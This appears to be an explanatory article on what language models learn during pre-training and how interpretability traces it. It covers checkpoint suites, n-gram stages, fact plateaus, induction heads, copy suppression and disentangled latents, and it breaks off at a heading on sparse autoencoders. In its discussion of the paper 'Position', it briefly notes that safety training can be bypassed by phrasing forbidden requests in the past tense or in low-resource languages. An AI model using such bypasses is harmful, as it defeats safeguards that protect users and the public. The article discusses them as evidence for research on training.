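# What language models learn in pre-training, and how far interpretability explains it

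## Pre-training, checkpoints and what an explanation of learning must supply

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of its training. Developers start with random numbers as the network's weights and adjust them over billions or trillions of tokens of text until the predictions are good, without writing in any grammar or facts. Later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions or to refuse some of them, start from the pre-trained weights.

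By then the network carries out computations that nobody specified. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Interpretability researchers try to find out what models learn by examining the inside of the network as well as its answers. Most of this research concerns finished models. In a smaller branch, developmental interpretability, researchers follow a network through training to find out how its internal parts form.

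### How next-token training works

A good model gives "sugar" a high probability after "I like my coffee with cream and", an example from Trott in *How a model got its weights*. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.30 for 0.1 and 4.61 for 0.01. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens, so a text of just those three tokens has a loss of 2.53. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,304 would have a loss of about 10.8, which is roughly the loss of an untrained network.

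Trott points out that because the loss is an average over thousands of contexts, it can fall smoothly while the model acquires quite different abilities at different times. This is one reason researchers look inside the model as well as at the loss.

The network turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector that a layer computes for one token is called an activation, and in a model with a billion weights it might have 2,048 entries. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to a running sum. After the last layer, the network scores each vocabulary token v by taking the dot product h · w_v, where h is the final vector and w_v is a row of weights stored for that token. These rows form the unembedding, or readout. The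 network then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

A training step then works backwards through the network to find which small change to each weight would lower the loss on the current batch of text, and makes those changes. The effect is easy to picture at the readout. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes each prediction as pulling the correct token's row towards h and pushing all the other rows away. A step's effect on the deeper layers is harder to see, so researchers use interpretability to investigate it.

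### Checkpoints, seeds and the public suites

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Most developers publish only the last one, or none, so research on learning depends on a few groups that release checkpoints from throughout training.

The standard resource is Pythia, a set of models released by the research group EleutherAI (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the smallest has 48 attention heads while the largest has 1,440. Each size has two versions, one trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, every size saw the same text in the same order, and a tool rebuilds the exact batch for any step, so a researcher can compare a change in the weights with the text the model saw just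 before it. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step to 143,000. One step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so step 512 comes after about 1.1 billion tokens, step 1,000 after about 2.1 billion, and the end of the run after about 300 billion.

Pythia originally had one run per model and dataset, so a finding might come from the training recipe or from that run's seed, the number that fixes its random choices. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs for each of five small model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, on the same checkpoint schedule. Changing the seed changes both the starting weights and the contents of the batches, because the training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. Overall accuracy hardly depended on the seed. Of the fifty runs, including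 the originals, only two were outliers, both at 410 million parameters and both with sudden spikes in the loss.

On two sets of science questions, agreement on individual answers between models trained with different random seeds reached about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled near 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two runs can therefore earn the same score with noticeably different answers, and a description of one network's internals may apply only to that network.

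Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the OLMo family of models. *Olmo 3* (November 2025) came with the data, code and checkpoints from the whole training process. This was enough for Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) to train the model again on Google's hardware and match the original on held-out tests, as they report in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*. The latest release, presented in *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026), is explicitly modelled on Pythia. It has five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints. Four fifths of their layers are recurrent and have no ordinary attention heads, so findings about heads in Pythia may not apply to these models.

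BLOOM, a model family that reaches 176 billion parameters, has only eight checkpoints for the size with the fewest, according to the Pythia paper. In *Apertus*, a Swiss project, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and released intermediate checkpoints. They used a variant of the loss that discourages verbatim recall, so the loss values are not strictly comparable with Pythia's. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued training from those weights with images and audio added, so the newer checkpoints record only later learning.

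The checkpoint suites differ most in how they cover the start of pre-training. The comparison below draws on the releases themselves and on the checkpoints listed in three studies: *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026).

| Suite | Earliest checkpoints | Spacing afterwards | Source |
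|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, PolyPythias | steps 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512 | 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) | van der Wal and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 7B | step 150, then 600 | 1,000 steps or less up to step 9,000 | He and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 1B, early-training release | step 0, then 1,000 | 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens), to step 36,000 | *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* |
| Olmo 3 7B | step 0, then 1,000 | about 4 billion tokens | *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*; *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |
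| Olmicro | no finer early schedule | 1,000 steps for most of training | Ai2 |
| Apertus 8B | 210 billion tokens | about 210 billion tokens | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |

Some replications of the older model GPT-2 also have early checkpoints. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists steps 0, 10, 20 and 40 among them. Early checkpoints matter because a good deal happens before step 1,000. The PolyPythias models start to give better than random answers around that point, so a suite whose first trained checkpoint is step 1,000 leaves out the changes that lead up to this improvement. Apertus is the extreme case, with its first checkpoint after 210 billion tokens, or 70% of the tokens in a Pythia model's entire training.

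Pythia, the suite with the best coverage of early training, is also the most dated. Its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and handles only 2,048 tokens of context, according to Ai2. Much of what researchers know about the first thousand training steps therefore comes from weak models.

### Four questions

A full account of how a model learned something has to show what the model represents, whether it uses that representation, when the representation formed, and why training produced it.

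The traditional tool for studying what a model represents is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Sparse autoencoders serve the same purpose by breaking activations into many separate units, without anyone specifying the properties in advance. Neither tool shows whether the model uses the information it represents. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, stresses that a successful probe establishes a correlation, and that the information may be present but unused. A powerful probe may even compute the property itself from activations that encode it only indirectly.

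Testing whether a model uses what a component computes requires an intervention. Researchers can switch the component off (ablation) and see whether the behaviour suffers. They can also transplant an activation. For example, they run the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, save the component's output, and insert it while the model processes a sentence about the Colosseum. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component has a causal role in the answer.

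Finding out when a model learned something requires earlier copies of its weights. Trott describes a study that applies the first two kinds of test throughout training. It examined how well Pythia models tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and in "friendly lamb". This ability improved sharply around step 1,000 in the models tested. At about the same time, two of the four heads in one layer of the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, began to attend from "lamb" to the word that disambiguates it. The timing alone is weak evidence that these heads caused the improvement, so Trott and a co-author ablated such heads at every checkpoint and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads. Early in training, the ablations did no damage because the ability had not yet developed. Later, they reduced the ability but did not eliminate it.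 The effect was less clear in larger models, where several heads seem to share the same function.

When a model learned something can depend on whether one is dating a representation or its use. He and colleagues took the activation that Pythia-1B computes at step 1,000 for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". That checkpoint's own readout favours the wrong verb, "is", but the finished model's readout, applied to the same activation, favours "are". Dating grammar by the model's outputs would therefore place it later than dating it by the activations, and both measurements would be correct.

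A finished model supports tests of representation and use because both are facts about how its present weights behave. But those weights contain no record of the order in which their parts formed. It is also unsafe to infer that a component formed because it is useful. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a case where that inference, drawn from the finished model alone, would have been wrong. Neurons that fire for only one output class had seemed a promising way to understand how networks work. Later experiments found that such selectivity could harm performance, and further work traced it to a leftover of early training.

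Even a complete series of checkpoints would not be enough to determine what causes a structure to form. If one structure always appears before another, the first may cause the second, or both may depend on an earlier change. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to retrain the model with one factor altered and see which structures no longer form, or form later.

### Predicting, intervening, designing

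*Position*, which appeared in June 2026, is the fullest statement of why this effort is worth making. Its lead author, Biderman, also led Pythia. She and her co-authors criticize AI developers for behaving like a film crew that leaves its mistakes for post-production. When a model misbehaves, developers patch it after training, and the patches are superficial. Safety training can fail when a user puts a forbidden request in the past tense, or in a language with little training data. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for "CEO", the company added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which changed the pictures but left the association in the model.

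Biderman and colleagues argue that the better question is why the model developed the behaviour. An explanation of the training process would apply to every model the process produces, not just to one set of weights. They name three increasingly difficult abilities as signs that such understanding is growing: predicting a property of a model from its training set-up, intervening while a run is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance.

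Prediction already works for some quantities. Developers routinely forecast the final loss from model size and computing budget, and a trend line through the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest model's benchmark average to within 0.3 points. There is also at least a modest example of intervention. In the 2023 Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% or 21% of some runs with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and gender bias fell on the targeted benchmark. Design is still mostly out of reach. Matching an image model's training pictures to official labour statistics does not make it draw women in each profession as often as those statistics would suggest, and according to *Position*, no known training method does.

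They call these abilities necessary for understanding but not sufficient. The Olmicro trend line, which is not their example, illustrates why. It predicts a score but contains no information about what the larger model learned or how. Likewise, a developer with enough computing power could try recipe after recipe until one gave the desired result, without knowing why it worked. The pronoun experiment goes further because it establishes that text from late in training influences the bias, but the steps between text and behaviour remain unknown.

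It is less clear whether the abilities are strictly necessary, since astronomers understand a great deal about stars without being able to intervene on one. Requiring them still seems fair for language models, because researchers can rerun the training, at least at small scale, and a theory that never helped them train models differently would be hard to believe.

The most serious rival view is that no such theory is needed, because engineers can keep trying things at scale, measuring the results and fixing what fails. Nearly everything impressive about language models came about this way, and Biderman and colleagues do not deny it. They reply that this success is local, so failures are surprising and what works at one scale is a poor guide to the next. That seems right for particular behaviours but less so for averages, where the Olmicro forecast held up well. One of their own historical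 parallels can also be used to support the engineering view, since the Wright brothers flew using carefully measured tables of lift and drag before the full theory of aerodynamics was developed.

Sceptics argue that networks are too complicated, or training too random, for any worthwhile theory. Biderman and colleagues have the easier case here, since thermodynamics and genetics both give good predictions about random processes. They concede that theories of AI may remain approximate and limited to particular domains. A newer position is that AI systems should do the research, and that people needn't understand the results as long as the models improve. Biderman and colleagues reply that this confuses optimisation with understanding. Their objection applies to opaque results, though, not to automation as such. An AI system would help their programme if it ran the hundreds of altered training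 runs needed to answer causal questions and reported the results clearly.

Some safety researchers say that deployed models are causing harm now and that patches are the available remedy. The authors accept that such measures are often necessary, but they blame the habit of patching for recurrent failures, such as prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. There is plenty of evidence that patches fail, but much less that training designed from a better theory would prevent the same failures, because hardly anyone has such a theory yet.

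## What models acquire during pre-training, seen from predictions and circuits

A theory of pre-training needs a record of what models learn and in what order. Researchers can build much of that record by scoring the predictions of successive checkpoints and ablating attention heads to see which ones matter, without breaking activations into latents.

### Word frequencies first, then longer sequences

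In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five small models from different seeds and had the checkpoints continue short texts. An untrained model followed "This is" with random words. After training on 3.3 million tokens, it produced commas and then "the the the the", and after 33 million it kept repeating "of the first". By 330 million it wrote "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

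To measure this progression, they compared the networks' predictions for a million tokens with those of n-gram models, which predict from counts alone. A unigram model uses only a word's overall frequency. A bigram model also uses the previous word, so it estimates the probability of "first" after "the" as the count of "the first" divided by the count of "the". The networks' predictions were closest to the unigram model's after training on about 33 million tokens, and then to those of the two-, three-, four- and five-word models in turn.

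Frequency also largely determines when a model learns a token. It accounted for 76% of the variation in learning time, and the token's 5-gram probability added almost nothing. Frequency explained only 27% of the variation in how well the model finally predicted the token, and the 5-gram probability explained a further 33%. The models also got worse at predicting some tokens for long stretches of training, and they relearned only some of those tokens.

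These were five runs of one small architecture. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen checked how general the pattern is, using 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained some of the models themselves, including Mamba and RWKV models, which process text recurrently instead of with attention. The n-gram stages came in the same order in every model. Three simple quantities (a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context) explained 86 to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions at the height of the frequency stage. After the earliest training steps, these quantities always explained at least half of the variation.

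A model that understood a sentence would also favour common phrases, so a good fit does not mean that the network works by looking up n-gram counts. The fit also weakens most in the largest Pythia models, at the stage when they begin to outperform the smaller ones on benchmarks. Their advantage presumably comes from the part of their predictions that n-grams do not explain.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction itself may make models go through these stages. That is plausible, though their recurrent models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. The amount of text does not determine when models reach each stage. Models trained on half a million tokens per step generally reached each stage in fewer steps than Pythia, which was trained on two million per step, so they needed less text.

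### Grammar

Models show the first signs of grammar during the n-gram stages. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect endings, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". The full stop rules out continuations such as "I love book clubs". Pythia models with 70 million and 12 billion parameters both began to favour the correct forms by about 100 million tokens, or roughly step 48. The preference levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, with correct forms about 30 to 35 times as probable as incorrect ones.

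Some of this may not be grammar in any deep sense, since "love books" is a more common sequence than "love book". *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tests small models every 100 steps on BLiMP, a standard test that also uses pairs of sentences. A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so chance is 50%. Counts of short word sequences help least when other words separate the subject from the verb. Pythia-1B still wrongly favoured "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000, about twenty times as far into training as the first preference for correct word forms.

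*Tracing Morphology* also concludes that models acquire word forms before word meanings. To track meaning, it compares a word's vector at each checkpoint with its vector in the finished model. The similarity starts to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levels off after 100 billion. This is a weak measure of meaning, because a vector can keep changing with the rest of the network while the model uses the word equally well. The estimates of when models learn word forms are more trustworthy because they are based on predictions.

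### Facts

Grammatical patterns recur in almost every sentence, but a fact about one person may appear in only a few documents. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how small models learn individual facts by training them on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer, in varied wording. The test used wordings the model had not seen for that person, so reciting a remembered sentence would not help.

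The researchers also calculated the lowest loss a model could reach if it had learned how common each answer was but nothing about any individual. If 100 birthplaces were equally common, this baseline would be the natural log of 100, or about 4.6. During training, the loss fell quickly to the baseline, plateaued, and then fell further as the model began to connect names with attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

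Zucchet and colleagues argue that during the plateau the model builds the attention patterns that recall requires. To predict a birthplace, a late layer has to attend to the person's name. Until it does, the training signal spreads over irrelevant words and little of it reaches the name. They tested this by training new models from scratch while overwriting their attention patterns with those of a saved checkpoint. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated it. Very early patterns were worse than untrained ones, apparently because attention had first gone to the words that indicate the type of attribute.

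The experimenters changed the attention and the plateau disappeared, which is better evidence than a coincidence in timing. This doesn't explain why more people should mean a longer plateau. Perhaps each name then recurs too rarely to give a strong signal for building the attention. Consistent with this, the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, although the rarer people then took longer to learn. As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they also began to give overconfident answers about people they had never encountered.

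A real model may also have a fact available for one kind of question and not for another. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of two Olmo 3 models, using six formats that included open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. They reasoned that if all formats draw on one store, a fact that a model can retrieve in any format should be available in every other format the model has mastered. In symbols, if E(f, t) is the first checkpoint at which fact f is available in format t, then

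E(f, t) ≤ max(first appearance of f in any other format, first checkpoint at which the model is competent in t).

This failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases for the 7-billion-parameter model, and in 50.3% for the 32-billion one. With a stricter threshold for counting a fact as known, the larger model's failure rate fell to 33.5%, on fewer cases. Facts that the model could produce unprompted by options carried over to other formats much more often than facts it could only pick out from a list. Part of the failure may reflect half-learned facts, since it takes less knowledge to recognise "Paris" among four cities than to supply it.

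Elhelo and colleagues also looked for separate storage in finished models. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads whose removal would damage that combination and little else. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, removing such a set for countries' official languages cut accuracy by 29 to 89% in its own format and by at most 8% elsewhere. Because the search selected for this separation, the result shows that separable parts exist but doesn't measure how much the formats share.

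### Induction heads and their later fate

Other abilities depend on the text in front of the model more than on stored facts. Take the sequence A B C A B. A model that makes use of the repetition should predict C, even if the tokens are random and the sequence never occurred in training. An induction head does this together with another head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C now carries a record that B came before.
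2. At the second B, the induction head searches for a position with that record and attends to C.
3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the score of C as the next token.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads formed abruptly in the models they trained at Anthropic, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models' use of context improved in the same window. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Models with one layer, where an induction head would have no head in an earlier layer to rely on, developed no induction heads and gained little ability to use context.

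The new heads also cause mistakes. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name the text had already used. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

In small models without feed-forward layers, ablating induction heads removed almost all of the benefit from context. For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied mainly on evidence that induction heads formed at the same time as the benefit from context increased, and they had only 15 checkpoints to establish that timing. They acknowledge that a broader change could be responsible. If layers learn at this point to build on each other's results, induction heads and other mechanisms could all appear together.

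Later work found that induction heads matter less than earlier work suggested for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task, such as "give the capital of this country". Inserting that output can restore correct answers when the examples in the prompt have shuffled labels. In the twelve models tested, accuracy depended mostly on the function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads.

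Olsson and colleagues had measured something different, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, so they were not simply wrong. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap narrowed as models got larger.

Across training checkpoints, many function-vector heads began as induction heads and lost much of their induction behaviour as the new function developed. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more abstract function-vector mechanism. The sequence fits that idea but does not establish it, though it does show that a head can be an induction head for only part of training.

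### A skill that gets worse before it gets better

Copying from context can lead a model to wrong predictions until something else suppresses it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia models sentences in which one person's name appears twice and another's once. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". They measured the score (logit) of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, so a negative value means that the model favours "John".

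Pythia-160M started near chance and then fell below it. At step 2,000, the mean difference was −0.753, and the model gave the right name the higher probability in only 32% of prompts. Both names were unlikely predictions at that point, with the repeated name at 2.4% and the correct one at 1.2%. By the end of training, the mean difference had risen to +3.790. Accuracy also fell below chance in all nine additional PolyPythia runs of this size, to 28% on average.

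To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin used one set of prompts to pick out attention heads that seemed to harm the model's predictions, then tested the same heads on new names and sentences. When they replaced each head's output with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated, the logit difference improved by 0.804. When they changed only the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' effect shifted towards the new name, so the heads were copying a particular name.

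In the finished model, another head counteracts this by attending to the second "John" and lowering that name's score. At step 2,000 it gave that word less than 1% of its attention, and a thousand steps later 85%. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B each have a head that does the same job. In all three models, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the suppressing head's final weights into the checkpoint at the low point (step 2,000, or step 1,000 for Pythia-1B) and left everything else alone:

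| Model | Logit difference at the low point | With the mature head's weights | Share of the eventual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 68% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 41% |

So the dip occurs because copying develops before the suppression that corrects it. The reason for this order is less clear. Suppression may be useless until there is copying to suppress, or the order may come from the training text. Dahiya and Blondin say that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training.

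### Sudden gains under a smooth average

Pythia-160M's loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, even while the model was getting worse at names and then recovering. Average loss can also hide sudden gains.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such gains without deciding in advance which skills to test. Their method, POLCA, splits up the loss by example and also by direction in the space of weights. For an example x and a direction b, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

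⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩,

which is the slope of that example's loss along b multiplied by how far the weights moved along b. A further term corrects for curvature. The directions are those in which the loss curves most sharply at various points in training. The method adds up the changes over time and then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The first test of POLCA used a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that require carrying a 1. In the group with the highest share of carries, only about half the tokens involved one, compared with 97% when POLCA was used. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups of tokens that shared a recognisable grammatical role, such as nouns that rename the noun before them.

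The addition result is persuasive because carrying is a definite skill that the researchers could check. The English groups are weaker evidence, since people refined their labels by hand and the method discards more than half the tokens for a typical direction. The definition of a breakthrough is also loose, because Kangaslahti and colleagues place it where a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. POLCA needs very frequent checkpoints, and so far it has worked only on models with three layers.

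A well-known objection to claims of sudden learning is that the suddenness comes from how researchers measure it. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the model's chance of getting each one right climbs steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. Its chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A test that gives credit only for a complete answer would therefore show a late surge, even though the model improved steadily.

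This objection is right about many benchmark curves, but it does not explain the cases above. The plateau for facts appears in the loss itself, which reflects partial improvement. Olsson and colleagues saw their transition as a bump in the overall loss, and it remained when they measured the use of context in another way. The dip in name copying is the hardest case for the objection to explain, because accuracy and logit difference both fall before they rise, and rescaling a steadily improving quantity cannot make it get worse first.

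How sudden a change looks also depends on the time axis. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is 1 or 2% of a large training run, so it looks very short on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis it is as wide as the step from 100 to 200 million tokens, because both are doublings. A claim that a change is sudden should therefore specify the measure and the timescale.

### What repeats across runs and sizes

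The broad course of learning is very similar across training runs. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba and RWKV models on identical text, and found that the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards, across both seeds and architectures. Individual tokens also have characteristic learning curves. Chang and colleagues found that a token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

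That is compatible with the PolyPythias finding that agreement on science questions fell to about 0.5 as training went on. Most words in ordinary text are fairly predictable, but a multiple-choice answer can depend on a small difference between two options, so models can agree on nearly all of their probabilities and still give different answers.

The order in which models learn skills is also fairly stable. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families on 91 small tasks. Models learned copying early, followed by changes of case, then changes of word form, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 would be an identical order. Models usually learned tasks that combine two skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", no earlier than the separate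 skills, though 22 of the 76 combined tasks were at least partial exceptions.

This result depends on how learning is measured. The orders agree when a task counts as learned at a fixed accuracy, but much less when it counts as learned at a fixed fraction of the model's own best score. Liu and colleagues defend using a fixed accuracy because a weak model can reach most of its own best score and still be unable to do the task. That is reasonable, but it means the finding is about when models become competent, not the shape of their learning curves.

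Model size can determine whether a skill appears. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tested four OLMo 2 models on comparing two entities. All of them relied first on how frequent the entities were and then on their position in the prompt. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept relying on position. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the correct method after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

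Individual components are the least consistent across models. Dahiya and Blondin found harmful repetition followed by suppression in two GPT-2 models from different training runs, but different heads did the suppressing in each. They also cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which found that an algorithm can persist through training and across model sizes while the components that implement it change.

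An account of pre-training has to explain at least these phenomena:

- Models pass through word frequencies and short sequences before longer ones, whatever their architecture.
- They favour correct word forms long before they handle agreement across intervening words.
- Facts can wait behind a plateau, and then become available for some kinds of question before others.
- Heads change function during training, and a skill can get worse while the average loss improves.
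- Runs share an order of learning but differ in their individual answers and in which heads do the work.
- Larger models sometimes find a method that smaller ones never reach.

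## How disentangled latents are learned

Attention heads are hard to use for tracking what a model learns, because a head can change its function during training. Single neurons are often no better, since many respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers therefore try to describe a network's activity using other units, called latents, and hope that each latent represents one thing. They call latents that do this disentangled, though the word has at least three meanings.

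### What "disentangled" can mean

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that the field has no widely accepted formal definition. The usual intuition is one latent per factor. If a single property of the input changes, such as the colour of an object in a picture, a single latent should change. One common score, the mutual information gap, compares the two latents that carry the most information about each factor:

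gap for factor k = [I(v₁; z_k) − I(v₂; z_k)] / H(z_k)

Here H(z_k) is the entropy of the factor, and I(v₁; z_k) and I(v₂; z_k) are the information that the best and second-best latents carry about it. Suppose colour has an entropy of 1 bit. If one latent carries 0.9 bits about it and the next carries 0.1, the gap is 0.8. If two latents carry 0.5 bits each, the gap is zero.

Other researchers use "disentangled" to mean statistically independent, so that the value of one latent gives no information about the rest. This can conflict with having one latent per factor, because real factors are often correlated. Texts in French mention Paris more often than other texts do, so a latent for French and a latent for Paris would be correlated even if each tracked only its own factor.

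Researchers can also test for independent causal control by changing one latent, passing the altered activation through the rest of the network, and checking that only the matching property of the output changes. A latent that tracks a factor perfectly can still fail this test, just as a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

### Variational autoencoders

The older route to disentangled latents is the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an input x, usually an image, into a mean and a variance for each of a few latents. The VAE then draws a random value for each latent, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from those values. A version called the β-VAE maximises

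E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

averaged over the data. The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x) is from a fixed prior p(z), normally a set of independent standard normal distributions. A latent that ignores the input, with mean 0 and variance 1, costs nothing. A latent with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 costs about 2.3β, so it has to improve the reconstruction by at least that much to be worth having.

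An ordinary VAE has β = 1. Raising β limits how much information the latents carry about the input, and it also pushes their overall distribution towards the prior, where they are independent. Researchers hoped that a model under a tight limit would use one latent for each real factor. FactorVAE, a later variant, penalises only the dependence between latents, because its designers thought the limit on information was unnecessary and undesirable.

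Locatello and colleagues proved that independence isn't enough to find the real factors. Take two independent factors z₁ and z₂, both with standard normal distributions, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Rotating z₁ and z₂ by 45 degrees gives u₁ and u₂. Because z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normals, their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same after rotation, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normals. But changing z₁ alone changes both u₁ and u₂. For any decoder that produces images from z, another decoder can produce exactly the same images from u by first rotating u back to z. A learner who sees only the images therefore cannot tell which pair of latents is the real one.

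The argument extends to factors with other distributions. One converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentile to the matching value of a normal distribution, rotates, and then reverses the conversions. For two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many such scramblings make every new latent depend on every factor. Unsupervised disentanglement is therefore impossible without assumptions about both the data and the learner, though it can succeed if those assumptions happen to fit.

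To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds on each of seven image collections. The seed and the settings mattered more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. With most methods, stronger regularisation made the randomly drawn latent values less correlated, but it made the encoder's means, which people normally use as the representation, more correlated. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different scores sometimes identify different models as disentangled.

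Some assumptions do fit language. Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, built a VAE for sentences around the attention mechanism, which uses "keys" to determine where to copy from and "values" for the content it copies. The model, QKVAE, has one set of latents for the keys and another for the values, and this architecture led it to separate a sentence's arrangement from its content. Changing the keys but not the values can turn an active sentence into a passive one with the same content. QKVAE learned this separation from unlabelled text, yet it transferred syntax or meaning between sentences as well as an earlier model trained on 50,000 annotated examples.

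But a VAE like this is a separate sentence model, and its latents do not show what another language model has learned. It also has few latents. The image models of Locatello and colleagues had ten.

### Superposition

A language model presumably represents far more than ten properties of its input, and probably more than a layer has dimensions. A layer with 2,048 dimensions can hold only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than this by using directions that overlap slightly. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so reading one feature also picks up about 2% of the other. The total error stays small if only a few features are active at a time.

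In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) created superposition on purpose. They started from a small transformer with mostly readable neurons, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer are active for any token. When they trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of these layers, each neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

Superposition may be less of an obstacle for some kinds of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons in ordinary models are as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders, and used these neurons directly to trace circuits.

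### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

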